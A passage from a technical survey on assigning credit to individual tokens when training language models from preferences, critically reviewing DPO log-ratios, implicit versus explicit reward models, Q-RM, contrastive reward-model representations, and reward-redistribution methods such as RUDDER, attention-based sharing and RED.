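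Three examples are too few to show how often this works, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. The task is also fairly easy, because the post directly contradicts each false detail. Usually nothing contradicts a wrong step in a mathematical argument so explicitly.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested the theory through search. If the log-ratios are advantages, searching for the partial response with the highest reward plus future value is the same as searching for the one with the highest probability under the trained model, because the intermediate values cancel. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each token. On 256 new posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate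 fell, which they interpret as over-optimising an imperfect reward. The improvement fits their theory but is weak evidence about individual tokens, since beam search can also help language models without preference training.

They also show that the log-ratio, averaged over the tokens that the reference model would write, is always negative once the two models differ. In the two-token example, the average for the first token is −0.06. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before using it as the reference. DPO then tends to lower the scores of both the preferred and the rejected responses, but those of the rejected ones more. A negative score in a good response therefore needn't indicate a mistake.

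### Nearly uniform scores and misplaced ones

Other examples of DPO's token scores are less encouraging. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a pair of responses to a prompt that asks for five numbers to be sorted in descending order and for the first number in the sorted list. DPO gave nearly the same reward to most of the tokens. It gave lower rewards to several wrong ones, including a "13" in the rejected response, but missed subtler differences. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem in which DPO gave large rewards to line breaks and overlooked the amounts of money that decided the answer. These are single examples too, chosen by researchers proposing an alternative. The preferences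 in the first example came from AI judgements in UltraFeedback, and those in the second came from checking answers.

Jiang and colleagues blame the plain sum of log-ratios, which they say treats all tokens as equally important. But a plain sum doesn't force the scores to be equal, as the two-token example shows. A more likely cause is that two separately written responses differ almost everywhere, so a tiny change to the score of each of several hundred tokens is enough to fit the label.

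Their remedy supports this explanation. They asked GPT-4 to correct only the faulty parts of each rejected response, then used the corrected version as the preferred one. The original pairs had matched a reference answer from the dataset with the model's own output. Ordinary DPO on the new pairs raised average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks from 61.3% to 63.4%, and giving extra weight to the changed tokens raised it to 65.1%. On four mathematics benchmarks, the same two steps raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.1% and then to 49.6%. However, much of the credit assignment comes from GPT-4's choice of which words to change.

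Researchers disagree about what a high token score means in a rejected response. In the theory of Rafailov and colleagues, it marks a good token in a bad response, while Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, treat it as a sign that the model has become too confident in bad text.

### Scores that change during training

Every log-ratio is zero when training starts, because the model and its reference are identical. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a small Qwen model with DPO on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback and compared the tokens with the largest log-ratios, positive or negative, early and late in training. Only 56% of these tokens were the same.

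Their method, Se-DPO, gives each token a weight, called its credit, and multiplies the token's log-ratio by it in the loss. A tiny neural network computes the credit from the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. They reason that a large log-ratio carries more information about the preference, but is less reliable where many tokens were plausible. Credits average 1 within each response, so the network can only move weight between tokens. Because the network ignores the log-ratio's sign, high credit means that a token matters, whether it is good or bad.

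In a separate run with Se-DPO, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were also in the final top fifth, compared with 20% expected by chance. Anyone using these scores to find the decisive tokens would therefore pick largely different ones depending on when training stopped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the high rewards for line breaks were a symptom of early training, but they didn't test this directly. They also acknowledge that potential shaping allows other token scores, and they adopt the log-ratio as a convention.

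Updating the credits throughout training improved results on two benchmarks of general instruction following. A reward model simulated the preferences by ranking five responses to each prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.8% and 36.2% after ordinary DPO. When the credits were frozen after an early stage, the results fell to 41.2% and 38.3%. The Se-DPO model wrote longer responses, but most of its advantage on AlpacaEval 2 remained after adjusting for length.

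On MT-Bench, however, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. A version trained on a different reward model's rankings scored 9.6 for writing but 4.5 for reasoning and 3.9 for mathematics. The method therefore seems to do worst on tasks where a single wrong step matters most.

### Log-ratios against a separate reward head

A DPO model can also rank whole responses by their total log-ratio, and this ranking is easier to test than its token scores. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares this ranking with that of an explicit reward model, which is a language model with a small added output layer, or head, trained to give each response one score. The comparison used Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and preferences from people and GPT-4.

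On new examples from the training dataset, the two kinds of model did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the time, and the log-ratio model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Lin and colleagues also used each reward model to label new responses for further rounds of DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the log-ratio model.

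The gap is puzzling because the two models can share the same starting network, data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace it to the way each update spreads to responses outside the training data. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden representation $h$, which tends to reflect meaning. The explicit model's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers for the complete response. If training changes only the head, one update on a pair changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ by an amount proportional to

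$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \big\rangle.$$

The new response gains if its representation resembles the preferred response's more than the rejected one's. Its words matter only through their effect on that representation.

For log-ratios, the corresponding formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the training pair. Each comparison has a coefficient, which is positive if the two tokens are identical and tends to be negative if they are different but plausible in the same place, as synonyms are. Raising the reward of a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

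To see why, suppose a model gives one-word answers to a question, with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%, and the training label prefers "Yes" to "No". An update raises the raw score for "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers the one for "No" by 0.5, leaving the other two unchanged. After the model rescales its probabilities to sum to 1, "Yes" has 56%, "Sure" 25%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 8%. "Sure" has lost probability even though it means the same as the preferred answer. Its log-ratio is −0.17, the same as that of "Nope", so the model has learned nothing about which of the two is better.

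Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, the log-ratio model ranks pairs of unseen tokens with an accuracy of exactly 50%, however long it is trained. An explicit model can rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad. Real training changes the representations and uses longer responses, so they also tested the prediction experimentally.

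A controlled test used four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, with agreement always labelled as preferred. Four small language models learned to rank these responses perfectly, whether the reward was explicit or a log-ratio. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still right every time, but the log-ratio models were right only about 2% of the time. They did far worse than guessing because training had shifted the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

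They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. The table gives the average accuracy at picking the better response.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
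| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Sensitivity to wording is a well-supported weakness of the log-ratios, but they didn't do badly when the subject changed. After training on UltraFeedback, they ranked mathematics and code responses better than the explicit reward models did. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

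The experiments also count against the rival explanation that log-ratio models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. On new networks, the log-ratio model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it produced no valid routes. Removing the reference model also didn't close the gap between the two kinds of model in how accurately they ranked responses.

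All these tests rank whole responses, but a response's log-ratio is the sum of its token scores, so the sensitivity to wording must come from those scores. A correct step in unfamiliar words could score below a faulty step in familiar ones. The same concern applies to implicit process reward models, which score the steps of a solution with log-ratios.

### Q-RM: scoring tokens without writing them

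Chen and colleagues respond to these problems by separating the two jobs. They argue that a DPO model's token scores depend too much on how likely the model is to write each token, since a model can be confident and wrong. Their alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), is a separate network that gives each token $a$ after prefix $s$ a score $Z(s,a)$. It never writes text, so its scores don't have to form probabilities. The loss compares the average score of the two responses:

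$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar Z(y^+) - \bar Z(y^-)) - \gamma\big).$$

Averaging removes the advantage of longer responses, and the constant $\gamma$ requires a clear margin between the two average scores. With Chen and colleagues' values of $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the averages must differ by 10 before the model gives the correct preference a probability of 50%.

The derivation starts in the same place as that of Rafailov and colleagues. It imagines a policy whose probabilities come from the scores $Z$, so that a token's advantage is

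$$\beta\Big(Z(s,a) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{Z(s,a')}\Big).$$

Calculating the sum requires scoring every token in the vocabulary at every position. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues assume that the best policy is almost certain of its next token at every position. The sum is then close to its largest term, and they replace the remainder, which varies from pair to pair, with the constant $\gamma$.

They guarantee that, for the best policy, $Z$ differs from its average at a prefix by the same amount as $Q^*$, the expected total reward after the token, differs from its own average. A reinforcement learning algorithm could then use $Z$ directly as an estimate of future reward. By their definitions, the two differences match only up to the factor $\beta$, but this matters little because they rescale the scores before training. A bigger gap is that the theorem applies to the best policy, not to the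 network that the simplified loss produces.

Dropping the sum also removes DPO's condition that probabilities must sum to 1, which fixed the split in the two-token example. Q-RM could add 0.5 to the score of A and subtract 0.5 from the scores of C and D after A without changing any response's average, and nothing in its loss would prevent this. Training would then favour A over B too strongly, because the algorithm treats each token's score as its full future reward. Whether Q-RM assigns useful scores to individual tokens therefore depends on the patterns that the network learns from many responses, as it did for the earlier methods that sum or average token rewards.

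The scores were useful in practice. For the mathematics experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled 108 solutions to each training problem from nine language models and paired right answers with wrong ones. This gave about 45,000 pairs for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 95,000 for MATH. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on these pairs, then used each to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. Before this training, the Llama model solved 63.1% of GSM8K and 27.6% of MATH.

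| Source of the reward | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response reward model | 66.3% | 27.2% | 67.6% | 29.6% |
| DPO log-ratios | 68.7% | 27.4% | 68.5% | 26.6% |
| Average of bounded token rewards | 66.1% | 30.9% | 65.0% | 29.2% |
| Q-RM | 72.2% | 33.0% | 72.1% | 34.5% |

PPO with Q-RM needed about one-twelfth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy on GSM8K as PPO with the whole-response model. On MATH, Q-RM led to a peak accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 28.2% for a process reward model trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. The two reward models learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of label.

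The third row of the table is an older method by Yang and colleagues. Like Q-RM, it averages token rewards in a Bradley-Terry loss, but it keeps each reward within fixed limits and has no margin. The two losses are so similar that the theory behind Q-RM may explain less of its success than these practical differences do. On AlpacaEval 2, with AI preferences from UltraFeedback, the older method did better with PPO (28.9% against 27.2%) and Q-RM did better with REINFORCE (29.3% against 26.4%).

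Chen and colleagues also ran one experiment with human preferences, on answering questions from a text. Three reward models scored the answers for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. PPO with Q-RM averaged 0.596, compared with 0.563 with DPO's log-ratios and 0.561 with the whole-response model. Nearly all the gain over DPO came from relevance and completeness rather than factual accuracy.

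On GSM8K, Q-RM was worse than both DPO and the whole-response model at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but training with it produced the best policy. Accuracy at ranking whole outputs was therefore a poor guide to how useful the token scores would be in training. The training gains are indirect evidence that Q-RM gave many tokens sensible scores. Measuring how often it finds the first wrong step would require human step labels like those in ProcessBench.

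## Contrastive training of a reward model's internal representations

Razin and colleagues traced an explicit reward model's accuracy on new responses to its hidden representations. The Bradley-Terry loss shapes these representations only indirectly, through the score of the complete response. Adding a contrastive loss can shape them directly, at points throughout the text, by pulling some pairs of representations together and pushing others apart. Robotics researchers had already shown that such a loss can train a network to estimate values without any rewards or preferences.

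### Learning values by recognising futures

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study agents that must reach any goal state they are given, such as a robot arm that has to push a puck to a particular spot. The researchers train a network, called a critic, that takes a state, an action and a second state, and predicts whether the second state came later in the same trajectory or followed some other, randomly chosen moment.

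The critic's output $f(s,a,g)$ is the inner product of two vectors, one for the state and action and one for the possible future $g$. Training maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,g^+)\big) + \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big),$$

where $g^+$ is a true future and $g^-$ a random one. To pick $g^+$, the algorithm looks a random number of steps ahead and favours the near future over the distant future. The best possible critic then outputs

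$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

For example, suppose a warehouse robot at a junction has a 30% chance of being at the loading dock later if it turns left and a 5% chance if it turns right. For a random moment in the data, the chance is 10%. The best critic gives the left turn $\log 3$, or 1.10, and the right turn $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. To reach the dock, the robot should therefore turn left.

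The denominator depends only on the goal, so it doesn't affect the ranking of actions. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the numerator is a value, namely the expected discounted reward of an agent rewarded for being at the goal. It is the value under the policy that produced the data, not the best policy.

The method worked well in simulation. On two robot-arm tasks performed from camera images, it succeeded less than half the time, but the competing methods made no progress. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, later compared ten contrastive losses on simulated robots and found that the original loss was among the least effective. The straight-line distance between the two vectors was the most reliable measure of similarity. The inner product is still used, however. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026)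 uses it to rank actions, and *PRTS* (2026) uses it in a robot model whose goals are written instructions.

### OPPO: one vector for the ideal trajectory

None of this training involves a judgement of quality. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, added one with a method called offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO). An encoder turns each complete trajectory into a vector $z$, and the method also learns a vector $z^*$ for an ideal trajectory. For a preferred trajectory $z^+$ and a rejected one $z^-$, the loss is

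$$\max\big(0,\; d(z^*, z^+) - d(z^*, z^-) + m\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. Training moves the vectors until the preferred trajectory is closer to the ideal than the rejected one by at least the margin $m$. Meanwhile, a policy learns to reproduce each trajectory from its vector. At the end, the policy receives $z^*$ and acts out the ideal.

With simulated preferences, OPPO's scores on nine walking, hopping and running datasets totalled 717.7. A similar policy totalled 683.0 when trained on a reward learned from preferences and 714.5 when trained on the true reward. With human preferences, OPPO totalled 382.2 on four walking and hopping datasets, against 334.9 for a method that first learns a reward. On four robot-arm datasets, OPPO totalled 355.3 and the other method 298.7.

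The preference loss improved the encoder as well as $z^*$. When Kang and colleagues stopped it from training the encoder, the total on three of the simulated-preference datasets fell from 200.4 to 184.2. But OPPO represents each trajectory with a single vector, so it doesn't score individual steps.

### Adding a contrastive loss to a reward model

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) train an explicit reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and add a contrastive loss on its hidden representations of individual tokens.

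For each preference label, the algorithm draws two pairs of tokens at random:

- **Positive pair:** a token at position $i$ in the preferred response and a later token, at position $j$, in the same response.
- **Negative pair:** a token at position $m$ in the preferred response and a token at any position $n$ in the rejected response.

In the baker problem, a positive pair could join the ends of lines 1 and 3 of solution A. A negative pair could join the end of A's line 1 to the end of B's line 2. The loss compares the representations $h$ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The combined loss to minimise is

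$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big) - \lambda\Big[\log \sigma\big(\cos(h_i^+, h_j^+)\big) + \log\big(1 - \sigma(\cos(h_m^+, h_n^-))\big)\Big].$$

Nath and colleagues print a plus sign before $\lambda$, but the expression in brackets should be maximised. Minimising the formula as printed would push tokens of the preferred response apart and pull them towards the rejected one. The minus sign matches the training they describe.

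They set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If the positive pair has a cosine of 0.6 and the negative pair 0.2, the contrastive term adds 0.62 to the loss. If training moves the cosines to 0.9 and −0.5, the term drops to 0.41.

### Reading a value for each token

After training, Nath and colleagues run every preferred response in the training set through the model and average the hidden representations of the final tokens. They call this average the goal state $h_g$. The score of any token $t$ is then

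$$Q_t = \cos(h_t, h_g).$$

They call this a Q-value and treat it as a measure of expected future reward. A token scores close to 1 if the text so far has a representation like that of a finished, preferred response. If the score turned negative at B's "48 + 18 = 66", that would suggest the solution had gone wrong there.

Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the goal state at this stage differs from the goals in training, which are single tokens from one pair of responses. Building the goal state from rejected responses made the scores less useful, as did building it from random tokens instead of final ones.

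### Ranking complete and partial solutions

For mathematics, Nath and colleagues used solutions that the Mixtral language model had written to training problems from GSM8K and MATH. They paired solutions that had right answers with ones that had wrong answers, and labeled the right ones as preferred. This gave 257,584 pairs from 12,518 problems. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama reward model on these pairs, one with the contrastive loss and one without.

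The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. These results use the ordinary reward score, not the cosine. In the last column, the training goals came from arbitrary responses, which could belong to different problems.

| Test set | Ranking loss only | With contrastive loss | Contrastive loss, arbitrary goals |
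|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The contrastive loss improved the ranking on all seven test sets, five of which contain problems from outside the training datasets. The largest gain was 0.09, on MATH. Most of the benefit disappeared when the goals were arbitrary, so it evidently depends on contrasting right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

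Training on tokens throughout the solution also seems to matter on harder problems. When both tokens in each pair came from the last tenth of a response, the AUROC on MATH dropped to 0.643, not far above the ordinary model's 0.618. On MAWPS and SVAMP, however, this version did about as well as the original.

To test partial solutions, Nath and colleagues cut off 50 solutions per problem at each tenth of their length and scored the partial text. The contrastive model was usually better at predicting which solutions would end in the right answer, and its accuracy rose more steadily as the partial solutions got longer. This is the most direct evidence that contrastive training improves estimates of value. However, the ordinary model is a weak baseline because it is trained only on complete responses. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that ordinary reward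 models given only the first halves of two general responses picked the better response only 48% to 60% of the time.

### Filtering solutions before a vote

Nath and colleagues used the cosine scores themselves to improve majority voting, which samples many solutions to a problem and picks the most common final answer. They took 50 solutions per problem and discarded any solution with a token that scored below zero.

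| | GSM8K, all solutions | GSM8K, filtered | MATH, all solutions | MATH, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | 84.8% | 86.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| Solutions with the right answer | 74.9% | 84.0% | 40.2% | 52.0% |
| Solutions discarded | – | 35.9% | – | 65.6% |

The filter removes wrong solutions more often than right ones, but it removes many of both. If it removed the same share of solutions from every MATH problem, the averages would mean that it discarded about 72% of the wrong solutions and 55% of the right ones. It may have discarded a smaller share of the right ones, since it probably keeps more solutions to easy problems.

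Some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a good step score should flag them. But Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in fewer than a fifth of MATH solutions with correct answers, so many of the discarded solutions were probably sound. The rule also rejects long solutions too easily, because one token with a score below zero is enough to discard a solution with hundreds of good tokens.

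This does little harm to voting, which needs only the most common answer among the remaining solutions to be right. Voting can also get the same benefit without token scores. When Nath and colleagues ranked the 50 solutions by the contrastive model's ordinary reward score and let only the top five vote, accuracy was 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8K. When the model trained without the contrastive loss chose the top five, accuracy was 54.0% and 84.3%. The contrastive training helped, but the improvement in voting could come entirely from better scores for complete solutions.

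A program could still use token scores to save computing time by abandoning a solution at its first negative score. Nath and colleagues calculate that this would avoid generating 55.6% of the tokens on MATH and 25.5% on GSM8K.

### Training policies and learning from human preferences

The better reward scores also led to slightly better policies. Nath and colleagues trained a CodeLlama model with PPO using each reward model and averaged the results over four runs. Accuracy with the contrastive reward model was 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.1% on MATH, compared with 79.3% and 43.4% with the ordinary one. Across all seven test sets, the average gain was 1.7 percentage points. DPO did almost as well on GSM8K and MATH but worse on the five other test sets. On algebra222, for example, it reached 64.8%, compared with 70.9% for PPO with the contrastive model.

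They left the cosine scores out of PPO and suggest adding them in future work. The policy results are therefore evidence that the whole-response reward is better, but they don't show whether the cosine scores credit each step accurately.

A separate experiment used human preferences from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, which contains 169,352 pairs of replies from an AI assistant, with the better reply marked in each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model picked the better reply in 68.2% of the test pairs with ordinary training and 70.5% with the contrastive loss. With about 8,550 test pairs, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to which pairs were chosen, though another training run might give a different gap. The benefit therefore isn't limited to checked answers, but this experiment again compared whole responses.

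Nath and colleagues also used the model trained on human preferences to steer writing. They built a new goal state from 20 replies that people had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. A search then favoured partial replies whose representations were close to this goal. GPT-4 rated the steered replies better than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples 54.8% of the time for helpfulness, 56.1% for correctness, 58.3% for coherence and 60.8% for complexity.

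Only this experiment used the cosine to guide a reply while the model was writing it. The scores helped choose between partial replies, but the replies could still contain errors. One reply that Nath and colleagues count as correct wrongly places the pound in the metric system.

### What the cosine can express

In Eysenbach and colleagues' theory, the critic's output can be any number, because a probability ratio can be arbitrarily large or small. A cosine must lie between −1 and 1, so it can express only ratios from 0.37 to 2.72. For one goal, the highest and lowest scores correspond to probabilities that differ by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the baker problem, the original policy succeeds 95% of the time after A's second line and 10% after B's. These probabilities differ by a factor of 9.5, which is more than a cosine can represent.

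The limit also affects training. The best cosine is 1 whether the true ratio is 5 or 50, so the loss does not train the model to rank one above the other. This matters less for a filter that only checks whether a score is above or below zero. The ordinary reward score is unaffected because the output layer can produce any number.

A common remedy is to multiply the cosine by an adjustable number and add an adjustable constant before applying the sigmoid. *SigLIP*, a Google DeepMind system that matches images with captions, does this. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) reports that SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 63.0% when training started with a multiplier of 10 and a constant of −10, but 53.7% when they started at 1 and 0. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that making both numbers trainable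 allows the loss to approach zero. Nath and colleagues describe applying the sigmoid to the raw cosine, which keeps the contrastive part of their loss above 0.31 however well the model learns. The constant probably matters more in image matching, which uses many negative pairs for each positive one, but a multiplier would widen the range of ratios for reward models too.

### One goal for every problem

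A robot's goal is a particular place, and an action is good if it makes that place easier to reach. The goal state for mathematics is an average over the endings of solutions to thousands of different problems, so it contains no information about whether the baker should fill 5 bags or 11. Similarity to this average can show that a text resembles a typical correct solution, but that is a weaker claim than saying the text is likely to reach this problem's answer.

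The cosine also adds little to the ordinary reward score. For partial solutions to GSM8K problems, the two had a correlation of 0.983–0.988. This is expected because the reward score is a weighted sum of the same hidden numbers that the cosine compares with the goal. With a more complex output layer, the correlation fell to 0.870–0.921. The token scores are therefore best understood as the reward model's score for an unfinished response, on a different scale.

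### Which steps the training compares

The proof that a contrastive critic learns a value also depends on how the algorithm samples its pairs. Eysenbach and colleagues start from every kind of action in the data, good or bad, and compare its true futures with random ones. Nath and colleagues always start from a token in the preferred response, so the critic is never trained on what tends to follow a token in a rejected response, which is what defines the value of a faulty step. They also draw their negative examples from rejected responses instead of from futures in general, so the formula for the best critic no longer applies without changes.

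The loss treats every token in a rejected response alike. In the baker problem, it pushes both B's correct first line and its faulty second line away from A. But B's first line has exactly the same representation as A's, because the text up to that point is identical, so the loss cannot separate the two. The model can learn that the first line is harmless only because similar lines also appear in preferred responses.

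A model can also partly satisfy the loss in an easier way, by recognising each text's wording or variable names, because positive pairs come from one text and negative pairs from two. Sampling both responses from the same problem at least prevents the model from relying on the topic, and such reliance may be why arbitrary goals worked so poorly.

### The evidence for finding errors

Nath and colleagues write that the token scores "pinpoint the exact logical error" in two GSM8K solutions, which they show as coloured text. In one, a customer buys three dozen donuts at 68 per dozen. The solution multiplies the price per dozen by the number of donuts in a dozen, and the scores drop at that point. Scale AI, the company where they did the work, uses the same example in its summary to show how the method locates an error.

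Both examples come from solutions that the filter had rejected. The paper's appendix shows four successful examples, including these two, and two in which the scores were too noisy to locate the mistake. Six chosen examples can show that the scores sometimes drop at an error, but measuring how often they drop at errors and at correct steps requires a systematic comparison with human step labels.

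The evidence for better ranking of complete solutions is much stronger, since the improvements appear on all seven mathematics test sets and in the human preference data, and don't require the cosine to be a true value. The results on partial solutions also suggest a better estimate of how a solution will end, but they don't show that a fall in the estimate is due to the step where it happens.

### A later test on number puzzles

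No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest test is a student report from Princeton by Shah, Wang and Yan, *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into a target number. For example, 3, 5, 2 and 6 make 8 as (6 − 2) × (5 − 3). A program checked the answers, and the critic learned from computer-generated solutions, not from preferences.

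They first tried to train small language models as critics, but the models were either too slow or learned almost nothing. They then built a much smaller network that took only the numbers as input. Because its first version could use the four starting numbers, it learned a shortcut, which was to check whether those numbers could produce a given later state and largely ignore the move in between. Its representations of the goals did little more than separate odd numbers from even ones.

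Shah and colleagues fixed this by removing the starting numbers and always using the puzzle's target as the goal. The new critic's representations were more informative, but its scores still made reinforcement learning worse. A Qwen model solved about 80% of the puzzles when it trained only on checked answers and about 70% when it also received the critic's scores. For a Llama model, adding the scores lowered the result from about 75% to 63%, although they had helped slightly early in training.

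They also replaced the learned critic with a program that searched every possible continuation to check whether the target was still reachable. With these exact scores, the Qwen model solved about 90% of the puzzles. Accurate feedback on the same kind of step helped, so the learned critic's errors are the most likely reason for the decline.

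## Dividing one overall score among tokens

A reward model trained on preferences scores every complete response. Reinforcement learning normally gives that whole score to the last token and nothing to the others. Developers can instead divide the score among the tokens, which takes fewer resources than training a step-scoring model.

### Moving reward without changing the total

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) defines two versions of a task as return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Return-equivalent versions have the same best policies. Any rule that moves reward within a response without changing the total produces a return-equivalent version, even if it puts the reward in the wrong places.

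Some divisions make learning easier than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a division optimal if the expected future reward after every step is zero, so that each step's reward reflects its full effect. They prove this requires each reward to equal the change in expected final reward. For text, these changes are the advantages, except that the first step also receives the starting value. In the baker problem, line 1 gets 0.78 and each later line gets its advantage as its reward, so the totals are still 1 for A and 0 for B.

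To approximate this division, they trained an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict an episode's total reward at every time step. They used each change in the prediction as a reward and added a correction at the end for any error in the predicted total. The total rewards came from game scores, not preferences. Across 52 Atari games, adding this method to PPO gave a higher final score in 29 and a lower one in 23, with the clearest gains in games with long delays. In Bowling, the reward moved to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. They warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

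### Sharing by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score using attention weights that the reward model has already computed. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, updates its representation of a token by taking a weighted average of information from the text so far, and attention weights are the weights in that average. The reward model computes its score from the final token's representation, so the method uses that token's attention weights in the last layer. It averages the layer's several sets of weights and rescales the result to sum to 1 over the response. Each token's reward is its weight times the score. With a score of 3 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the tokens get 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1.

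Chan and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for these rewards is also best for the original score. But the proof concerns the total reward, and standard algorithms update each token using only the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the second of two tokens can be X, which leads to a score of 4 and receives 25% of the attention, or Y, which leads to a score of 3 and receives 50%. The reward is 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, so training would favour Y even though X makes the better response. The rest of X's score goes to the first token, where it can't influence the choice between X and Y. Keeping part of the score as a reward at the end of the response reduces this problem.

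They tested the method on three tasks. A sentiment classifier scored film reviews, while reward models trained on human preferences scored assistant replies and summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
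| Assistant replies | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, attention-based credit matched the best result of ordinary training in fewer than half as many training steps. AlpacaEval 2.0's automatic judge preferred its assistant replies to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. But for assistant replies, spreading the score evenly across tokens produced most of the gain in reward, although an even split contains no information about which tokens were good.

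A large attention weight doesn't show that a token caused the score. Attention determines how much of a token's information enters the average, but that information may have no effect on the score. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and information worth 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and information worth 20, the second supplies the whole score of 2. Dividing the score by attention weight would give the first token 1.8 and the second 0.2. By the last layer, a token's representation also contains information from earlier tokens, so a full stop may receive the credit for the sentence it ends.

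Attention weights are also never negative, so if a response scores −2, every token shares the penalty, including those in correct lines. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest methods that can detect negative contributions but require more computation.

### Sharing by changes in the score

A reward model can also score unfinished text, because the layer that computes the final score works at any token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give each token the change in score when it is added:

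$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$. The same calculation works for whole lines. Take the baker solution that copies the faulty line and then recovers, and suppose the model gives the prompt alone a score of 0.2.

| Line added | Score so far | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 48 rolls | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 48 + 18 = 66 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
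| Selling removes rolls, so 48 − 18 = 30 | 0.8 | +1.7 |
| 5 bags | 1.4 | +0.6 |

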